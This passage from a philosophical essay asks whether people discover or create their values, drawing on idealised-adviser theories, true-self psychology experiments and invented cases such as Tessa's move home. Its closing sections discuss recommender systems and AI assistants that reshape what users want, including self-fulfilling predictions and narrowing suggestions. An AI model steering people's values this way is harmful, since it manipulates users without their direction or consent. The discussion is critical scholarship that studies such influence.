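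A more promising reply is to require less information. Norlin suggests that the adviser might know only what the person herself is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Murphy thinks a more modest condition might escape both sets of criticisms. A Tessa who had spent a year in each place, slept well and talked to people who had made the same move would still be recognisable, and the actual Tessa would have good reason to listen to her.

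But the more modest adviser makes the earlier difficulty worse. She hasn't learned everything, so her answer may depend a good deal on what she happened to learn and in what order. Giving her more information makes her less like Tessa, while giving her less allows more advisers with different answers to be equally qualified to speak for Tessa. There may be a level of information that leaves the adviser both recognisably Tessa and certain to give one answer, but we can't assume so.

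Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, also argues that a fully informed self can't reasonably want a person to want something unless it could justify the new desire to her. If Tessa would love the port only after experiences that nobody could explain to her now, a reasonable adviser couldn't simply tell her to love it. Shemmer argues that the desires that meet this condition don't match what we intuitively count as part of our well-being.

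### Values that are settled only in part

A defender of idealised values can accept that some questions have no answer, just as some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium. If they all reject such projects, he would be making a mistake by taking one up, even if they disagree about much else.

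Suppose every reasonable procedure, run on Tessa as she was in February, ended with her giving the town between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight and her career the rest. It would then be settled that she cared a lot about both. If she had decided to move to Dubai for a slightly larger salary and never visit London or the port again, she would have misjudged her values. But it would not be settled whether the town mattered more to her than her career. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly concludes that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for her.

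This seems a sensible account of many people's values, but it concedes that values are malleable to some extent. If Tessa now gives the town 55 per cent, she has settled a matter that her earlier values left open, much as Clara did when she decided that misleading people was dishonest. Someone who believes that values are fixed can say Tessa discovered whatever her earlier values had already settled, but not the answer she spent the month looking for.

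Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. The proposal relies on there being a fact about where extrapolation leads in harder cases. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game turns out, and it isn't obvious that the hunter-gatherer's wishes already implied anything like the computer scientist's.

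Yudkowsky allows that extrapolation may lead to several probable outcomes. He calls this "spread", whether the outcomes are truly random, already determined but unknown, or too hard to compute. A cautious AI might treat these cases alike, but they differ for Tessa, because she could find an answer that was determined but unknown, whereas she could only settle one that was open. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to leave options open where the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, and to shut down safely if human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. So his proposal can tolerate some indeterminacy, though the AI would have little to act on if the indeterminacy were total.

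### Putting a value into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in the 1970s that when people put into words what matters to them, they often partly discover their values and partly settle them. They start with a confused sense that something is important, and the words they find for it partly shape that sense. Yet he thought that some descriptions are more faithful than others, and that people can badly misunderstand themselves.

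In the first week of March, Tessa tells her brother that she feels guilty about their parents. He points out that they are healthy and busy, and that the thought of her moving in slightly alarms them. In the third week, she says that she wants to build things for people she knows. As soon as she says it, she remembers other things that seem to fit with it. She was very pleased when she mended the steps of the lifeboat station at nineteen, but felt little when one of her bridges won a prize. The guilt fades, and she begins to sketch the harbour wall.

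Her second description is more faithful than her first because it explains how she felt about the steps and the prize years before she thought of it. If she had said that she loved sea air, though she spent every visit indoors, the description would have been false. To that extent, she is discovering her values. But another description might have fitted the same memories equally well, such as that she wants to finish what her grandfather started when he built the wall. A woman who wants to build things for people she knows could be happy in another small town once she had made friends there, but a woman who wants to finish her grandfather's work could not. If nothing about Tessa in February favoured one description over the other, then she makes one true by adopting it and living by it.

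Taylor's view fits this kind of case very well. It also explains why people are so unsure whether they found or made their answer, since a good description captures real feelings they already had and also brings about a real change. But a person can mistake a flattering description for a faithful one. If Tessa had wanted to build things for people she knew only because it sounded better than being tired of her boss, she might still have begun to draw the harbour wall. We can check a description against what she did before she thought of it, preferably using incidents she didn't have in mind when she chose the words.

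### Commitment when reasons don't decide

Suppose Tessa has described everything as well as she can and is still torn between the town and the career. A well-known test of whether she values them equally is to improve one slightly. If they were equal, the improved one should now be better, so an extra £500 a year from the London firm should be enough to keep her there. She finds that it makes no difference. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes from cases like this that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equal.

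According to Chang, when a person's existing reasons don't decide between two options, she can commit herself to one of them and so create a new reason to choose it. If Tessa commits herself to the town, she gains a new reason to choose it, just as she would have gained one to choose London by committing herself to that. She can create reasons this way only when her existing reasons leave the choice open, so she couldn't make a miserable or cruel life the right one for her by committing herself to it.

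Carlsmith borrows from Chang a distinction between being passive and being active about one's values. A passive person treats every choice as an attempt to match a standard that already exists. If Tessa only asks what a better-informed Tessa would choose, and that Tessa asks what a still better-informed one would choose, and so on, none of them ever chooses for herself. Carlsmith thinks that at some point a person has to create a standard and not merely conform to one. He adds that she may do this even if every idealised version of her agrees. When a friend was upset by the thought that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and try to become someone else.

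One may object that a commitment like Tessa's is arbitrary. If she had a reason to commit herself to the town, then her reasons had already decided the matter, and if she had none, she might as well have tossed a coin. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer, but he points out that such a choice, unlike picking one of two identical things, doesn't leave a person indifferent. A shopper who picks one of two identical tins of soup doesn't mind if someone swaps it for the other, whereas Tessa, having committed herself, would mind very much if she woke up in London. And as with Clara's idea of honesty, a change in Tessa's values would still be a change even if she made it on a whim.

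But creating a reason isn't quite the same as acquiring a value. If Tessa commits herself to the town but feels nothing when the sea breaks through the wall, and has to remind herself each morning why she came, she has made something like a promise. She has come to value the town more only if her feelings and decisions follow the commitment. They probably will to some extent, because she will make friends there, spend her evenings differently and have less to do with bridges. By then it may be hard to tell how much of her love of the town came from the commitment and how much from living there.

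### What agreement after reflection would show

If we could run the month again with different trains, weekends and arguments, and Tessa chose the town every time, it would be natural to conclude that she had valued it more from the start. The conclusion would be premature. Let *w* be the share of the weight that the town has, and suppose that each week of reflection takes *w* halfway to 0.7:

*w*(next week) = *w* + ½(0.7 − *w*).

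If *w* starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.4, 0.55, 0.625 and 0.66 over the four weeks. If it starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.8, 0.75, 0.725 and 0.71. Wherever it starts, it ends up close to 0.7.

We can read the equation in two ways, and the numbers are the same on both. On the first reading, *w* is Tessa's *opinion* about how much the town matters to her, and 0.7 is how much it has mattered all along. She is discovering her values, and thinking for longer brings her closer to the truth. On the second, *w* is how much the town actually matters to her, and 0.7 is where this kind of reflection leads people. Perhaps anyone who spends a month looking at old photographs and listening to gulls comes to care more about home. In that case she arrives at a new value, and thinking for longer takes her further from the values she started with.

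It would help to put someone else through the same month, such as Tessa's brother, a pilot who has always found the port stifling. If he also finished at 0.7, we should suspect that the photographs and the gulls produced the result. If he finished at 0.2 by every route while Tessa finished at 0.7 by every route, the difference would have to come from them and not from the month. So agreement between different routes for one person is better evidence of discovery if people who start with different values also end with different ones. If everyone ends in the same place whatever they valued at first, we can't infer their original values from where they ended.

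Carlsmith mentions the extreme possibility of an idea so powerful that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it. All the versions would agree, but he might still think now that they had gone wrong.

Universal agreement also has less sinister explanations. Tessa and her brother may have looked at the port properly for the first time and learned that it is a kind and beautiful place, worth caring about. They would then have discovered something valuable in the world, but the brother, who used to feel only relief when his train left, would also have acquired a new value. Or perhaps they both loved the place all along, and he had hidden this from himself because he was afraid of having to stay. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what he did before that March. If he flew home in every gale to check on the wall, claiming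 that he needed the flying hours, he probably loved the place already.

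## Moral approval and the judgement that a change is genuine

A reader who likes Tessa's brother will probably hope that he loved the port all along, rather than that he once disliked it and changed. Psychologists have found that people who approve of a change are more likely to believe that it brought out something already there. So when we feel sure that a value is old or new, part of the reason may be whether we like it.

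### Good changes and the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied beliefs about the "true self", the person someone really is deep down. In one experiment, 130 people read descriptions of a man who had changed, such as a neglectful father who became loving or a loving father who became neglectful. Participants said whether the change came from the man's true self, from his "surface self" (things he had learned from society or other people), or from neither. They chose the true self more often when he had changed for the better.

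Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment online with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four with no moral significance, such as coming to prefer dogs to cats. Two groups read the moral changes in opposite directions, so a change for the better in one group's version was a change for the worse in the other's. Participants also rated, from 1 to 9, how true the person was being to the deepest part of himself after the change.

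| Change | Times people chose the true self, out of four | Average rating, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| For the better | 2.72 | 6.81 |
| For the worse | 2.14 | 5.23 |
| Morally neutral | 1.46 | 5.74 |

Partial eta squared measures the size of an effect. It is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains, setting aside what other factors explain. In the replication, it was 0.20 for the choices and 0.22 for the ratings, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 in the original experiment. The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than it first seemed. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2014 paper and records it as successful.

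The pattern held for alcoholism, where about 65 per cent of participants traced the change to the true self when someone got better, and 35 per cent when someone got worse. The pattern reversed for a boss, with 44 per cent choosing the true self when he improved and 59 per cent when he deteriorated. For a romantic partner, the direction made little difference. Approval makes people more likely to trace a change to the true self, but participants also did so for more than half of all the bad changes.

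A change can also come from someone's true self and still give him a new value. If Bob became compassionate because he had always been thoughtful at heart, his compassion may still have been new. Another of the 2014 experiments comes closer to the question of latent values, because it measured how far people agreed that there was "always something deep within" the person calling him to his new way of life, until this true self emerged. Conservatives tend to favour half of the changes it described, such as an atheist becoming religious, and liberals tend to favour the other half, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality.

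In the replication, liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 out of 9 on average and the conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives rated the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal changes 5.57. So when both groups read the same description of an atheist who found God, conservatives were more inclined to think that something in him had always been calling him to faith.

This effect was much larger in the replication, at 0.35, than in the original study of 201 people, at 0.04. Lee and Feldman let people describe themselves as independent instead of making everyone choose a side, which should have made the two groups more distinct. They also asked after every story whether the change was liberal or conservative, which may have made participants think more about politics. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain.

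In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Origgi suggests that we believe in a good true self because the idea protects our reputations, and Deroy compares the belief to a general optimism about human morality. The reply is that people think just as well of other people's true selves. This counts against Origgi's suggestion, since thinking well of a stranger doesn't protect my reputation, but not against Deroy's, since a general optimism about people would include strangers.

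### Judging what someone values

Moral approval also affects what people say about values directly. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) gave each of 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man named Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discrimination and acts on that feeling. In the other, he believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels drawn to equality and acts on that feeling. In both, he wishes he could get rid of the feeling.

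On most philosophical accounts, Jim doesn't value what he is drawn to in either story, any more than a smoker who is trying to quit values smoking. But the students were more willing to say that Jim actually valued equality than that he actually valued discrimination. Their average ratings were 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). They thought his feelings and beliefs were about equally strong in the two stories. Their judgements about whether his true self was drawing him did differ, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in what they said he valued.

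Fifty-four students is a small sample, and when people answer two questions in a row, a correlation between the answers doesn't show which judgement led to the other. But the result replicates earlier work by Knobe and Roedder. Newman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they directly altered people's beliefs about the true self, and they conclude that those beliefs affect what people think an agent values.

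The students may have been biased. Or the ordinary word "values" may imply some moral approval, so that it sounds wrong to say that anyone values discrimination. If so, we have to be careful when we use the word in psychology. The young man who trained himself to admire beatings now cares about toughness, thinks it appropriate to care about it, and plans his evenings around it, so he has a new value even if we are reluctant to call it one.

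### Intuitions about cases

These findings are a problem for arguments about value change that describe people and ask what we would say about them. Most readers approve when Bob becomes compassionate and Clara becomes more scrupulous about honesty, so they may be too ready to agree that Bob was always compassionate underneath. They may also be too ready to say that bad company changed the young gangster. Someone who believes values are fixed will therefore have an unfair advantage if they choose examples of moral improvement, and so will an opponent who chooses examples of moral decline.

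One remedy is to reverse the case. Suppose Bob used to be bored by shaken recruits and now sits up with them, while another officer, Keith, used to sit up with them and is now bored. We know equally little about what either man was like underneath. If we say Bob found the compassion he always had, we ought to say Keith found the indifference he always had, but most of us would prefer to say the job had hardened Keith. Unless we can point to something in Bob's past that has no counterpart in Keith's, we are judging the two men by how much we like the result.

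Another remedy is to use examples that nobody feels strongly about. Lee and Feldman found no clear difference in the ratings whichever way someone changed between cats and dogs, football and baseball, or a Mac and a PC. Ines's solitude and company are therefore safer examples than Bob's compassion. The one exception among the neutral changes was between city and country, where participants thought that a change towards the country was truer to the person. Tessa gave up London for a small port, so perhaps we should be a little warier of thinking that she was going back to who she really was.

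When a stranger changes for the better, it can be sensible to guess that he is discovering values he already had. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how far the average person's true self was morally good and how far it was bad, and the averages were 71.8 and 27.2. If most people do have some pity in them and few have a hidden taste for cruelty, then a callous man who turns kind was probably less callous than he looked. But liberals and conservatives made opposite guesses about the same strangers, so they can't all have been following the evidence. A guess based on people in general should also give way once we know how this man behaved before.

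The tendency also affects what people say about themselves. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, in *The True Self*, review research in which people regarded positive changes in themselves as discoveries of what had always been inside them, not as changes. They report that people think well of both their own true selves and other people's. Lee and Feldman, however, found that participants rated their own true selves at 82.8 for goodness, 11 points above the average person's.

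Nearly everyone approves of their current values, because part of valuing something is finding it appropriate to care about it. Suppose a woman leaves her law firm for a convent and her cousin does the reverse. Each will probably say that she has finally become herself. Either may be right, but each would probably say this even if her values had changed completely. People's accounts of their own lives are therefore biased towards discovery, which makes the fixed-value view look better than it should.

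People also have general beliefs about whether the true self is discovered or created. Schlegel, Vess and Arndt (2012) describe both ideas as common metaphors. O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton (2018) studied a similar difference between people who think a passion is already there to find and people who think one develops it. In one of their experiments, participants watched an engaging video about black holes and then read a difficult article about them. Participants whom the researchers had encouraged to think of interests as fixed lost more of their enthusiasm than the others.

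This suggests that a belief in fixed values can look true whether or not it is. A girl who thinks that people discover their passions takes up the violin, has a miserable third month, and concludes that she never had a love of music. She quits, and nothing afterwards contradicts her conclusion. If she had thought that a love of music takes time to grow, she might have kept practising until she developed one.

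### Three ways to come to love jazz

Approval can also distort our judgement when we dislike how a value came about rather than the value itself. Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert his friend had taken him to, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely, struggles at first, and ends up loving jazz as much as his friend. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members feel it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, software that picks what to show each user next, starts offering videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

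Suppose the police break up the cult, the drugs wear off, and two years later Elsa still plays Thelonious Monk when she is alone and is upset when a neighbour scratches the record. With the threat gone, she has no reason to pretend, and she loves jazz as much as Daniel does. What the cult did to her was wrong, partly because it changed what she values. If we said that her values hadn't changed, we would leave out some of the harm.

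So whether a change is genuine and whether it came about acceptably are separate questions. Ammann calls the second a question of legitimacy, a term she takes from political philosophy, where it concerns how an institution gets and uses its power. She applies it to the process and not to the result, so we can object to the cult without thinking there is anything wrong with loving jazz.

People can also discover their values through unacceptable means. Suppose someone slips Marta a drug that makes her talk, and she hears herself speak for an hour about the reservoir. She learns how much she has always loved open water. None of her values has changed, but she has every right to be furious.

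Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends largely on how much the person determines the process herself, and on whether she can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to listen and could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first few meetings freely, but the cult then exploited weaknesses in her psychology to keep her from directing the process. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley wasn't looking for jazz. The company designed its system to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann says legitimacy may come in degrees, and some cases may be neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

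The proposal fits these three cases well but has trouble with others. Finley can close the app at any moment, but after three weeks doesn't want to. A process that changes what someone wants can leave her free to stop while ensuring that she never will, and a skilful cult could keep its members this way without locking them in. We would need to ask whether she could have stopped while she still had her old values, and whether she understood what was happening to her.

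Fin chose to become a father, but once Elsie was born he couldn't stop fatherhood from changing him. Even so, the change doesn't seem illegitimate. A reader of Ammann's essay compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway, and suggested that they can be acceptable if the person would endorse them both now and after ideal reflection. Ammann saw the appeal of this but was wary of relying on an idealised self, because a person may have more than one and we don't know what they would say. Fin's consent beforehand seems to matter more than his ability to turn back, although he couldn't know exactly what he was consenting to.

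Children are a harder case. Ruth didn't choose her grandmother, and at eight she couldn't redirect the influence of those summers. If legitimacy depended only on self-determination, most of what parents and teachers do would be illegitimate. Ammann calls her account provisional and says she wants to test it on parenting and education. It may need to distinguish influence that leaves a child better able to judge for herself later from influence that keeps her from doing so. Ruth's grandmother might have the first kind of influence by telling her what prison was like and then letting her argue.

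### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and walks off saying they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want only what they can get. Did the fox's values change, or only what he said?

The fox who calls the grapes sour may be saving face, and still want them as much as ever. He may have persuaded himself that they are sour, in which case he likes sweet grapes as much as before but has a false belief about these, like the man who took petrol for gin. Or he may have stopped caring about grapes. The fable's wording suggests a change of belief, because "sour" describes the grapes and not the fox. His values would have changed only if he had stopped caring about grapes, and only if he had valued them before and not merely craved them.

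We might test whether the fox wanted the grapes all along by bringing a ladder and seeing if he climbs it at once and eats. But like the electro-fink, the ladder may produce the desire we are testing for. A fox who had truly lost interest might get it back on seeing that he could reach the grapes. It would be better to know what he did in the meantime, for example whether he minded when he saw a bird eating them.

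With people, it matters a good deal whether a value has been lost or only hidden. Suppose Nadia grows up in a country that doesn't let women study engineering. At twelve she takes radios apart and says she will build bridges. At thirty she says she never cared about engineering. If she still slows down at every building site, she has probably hidden the wish, perhaps from herself too. If she walks past without looking and is bored when her son talks about cranes, she has probably lost it.

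The experiments on the true self suggest that we should be careful about believing that deep down she still wants to be an engineer. People who are angry about the law will be drawn to this belief, but it can be false. Even if it is, the law is no better, because a law that took away her love of engineering did her at least as much harm as one that only kept her from acting on it.

Nadia's case also shows a gap in the standard of self-determination. Nobody drugged or manipulated her, and nobody directed the change, so it looks more like growing out of a hobby than like Elsa's case. The problem seems to be that the law unjustly removed the option and her wishes then adapted to its absence. Elster contrasts this sort of unintended adaptation with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. A woman who deliberately learns to love gardens after an injury ends her climbing has directed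 her own change, but Nadia hasn't. Many unintended changes are harmless, though, such as gradually becoming a morning person, so we also have to ask whether the limits that produced the change were fair.

### Machines that can change what people want

Ammann warns AI designers against both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and blocking legitimate ones. She thinks AI systems can influence these values by selecting the information people see or by pushing their thinking towards certain conclusions.

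A recommender may cause illegitimate changes because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If it predicts that Finley will like jazz and shows nothing else for a month, Finley may come to like jazz, and the prediction will look accurate. On the fixed-value view, we could only say that the system had found out what Finley liked or had misled Finley about it. We can say that the system may have produced the taste it predicted only if we accept that values are malleable.

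Preventing legitimate change is a less obvious harm. Ammann borrows C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people adopt a simple measure of something they care about and gradually stop noticing what it leaves out. A student who begins by wanting to understand history may end up wanting only high marks. Ammann thinks AI systems will strengthen this effect because they pursue explicit targets very efficiently. She imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If it suggests only things that suit the values he already seems to have, he is less likely to come across anything that would give him new ones.

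If values were fixed, this would do little damage once the assistant had identified them correctly. If values can change, even a perfectly accurate picture of what George values today may be a poor guide to how to treat him. But a narrow suggestion doesn't necessarily wrong him, since he can also ask his sister for ideas. Ammann's worry is most serious if people come to rely on such systems in most parts of their lives.

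AI systems could change people's values, but it is less clear how much they already have. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. But moods pass, and someone who posts gloomier messages for a week hasn't changed her values. They also cite a study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised. That is closer to a change in values, although people can become less polarised by changing only their beliefs about their opponents.

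Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether a system that can change what someone wants should serve her wants from before the change or after it. They model the problem with a version of the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from one state to another and a reward function scores the results. The reward function usually stays the same throughout. In their version, as Kanwal and Tran describe it, the person's reward function is part of the state, so the system's actions can alter the standard for judging those actions. Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods of training AI systems tacitly favour the preferences a person has at a particular time. For example, methods that learn from demonstrations favour her earlier preferences, while methods that learn from her later feedback favour the ones she has after the system has affected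 her.

Finley's case shows why no neutral answer is available. Before the change, Finley might score an evening of films at 5 and an evening of jazz at 2, and after it, films at 4 and jazz at 9. The earlier preferences favour leaving Finley alone with the films, while the later ones favour steering Finley towards jazz, as the system did. Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule, on which a system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences that person might have. The rule forbids steering Finley towards jazz, because jazz scores lower than films by the earlier preferences. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would therefore often recommend doing nothing in practice.

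The rule might also keep a system from helping Daniel. His first evenings of jazz bored him, and if we scored only his enjoyment, the rule would require his friend to stop inviting him. But Daniel also wanted to understand what his friend heard in the music. If we count that wish among his earlier preferences, helping him may be better by his old standards as well as his new ones, which isn't true of Finley.

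Kanwal and Tran's own proposal makes room for such wishes by dividing a person's preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. They write the next moment of an interaction as a draw from a probability distribution,

(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ),

where *x* is the state of the world, *θ* the person's preferences, *b* her beliefs, *a* what the system does and *m* how it presents things. They would have the system improve her well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her.

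The model rightly distinguishes *θ* from *b*, but the system can observe neither and has to infer both from what the person says and does. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that the system can't separate them without further assumptions about her.

One of Kanwal and Tran's limits, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with. Elsa might easily meet this requirement. She loves jazz now, and if the cult had done its work a little more thoroughly, she would be grateful to it. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, so they wouldn't approve of what the cult did. But those limits have to rule out Elsa's case for a reason other than her final opinion of it, without also ruling out the friend who took Daniel to a concert.
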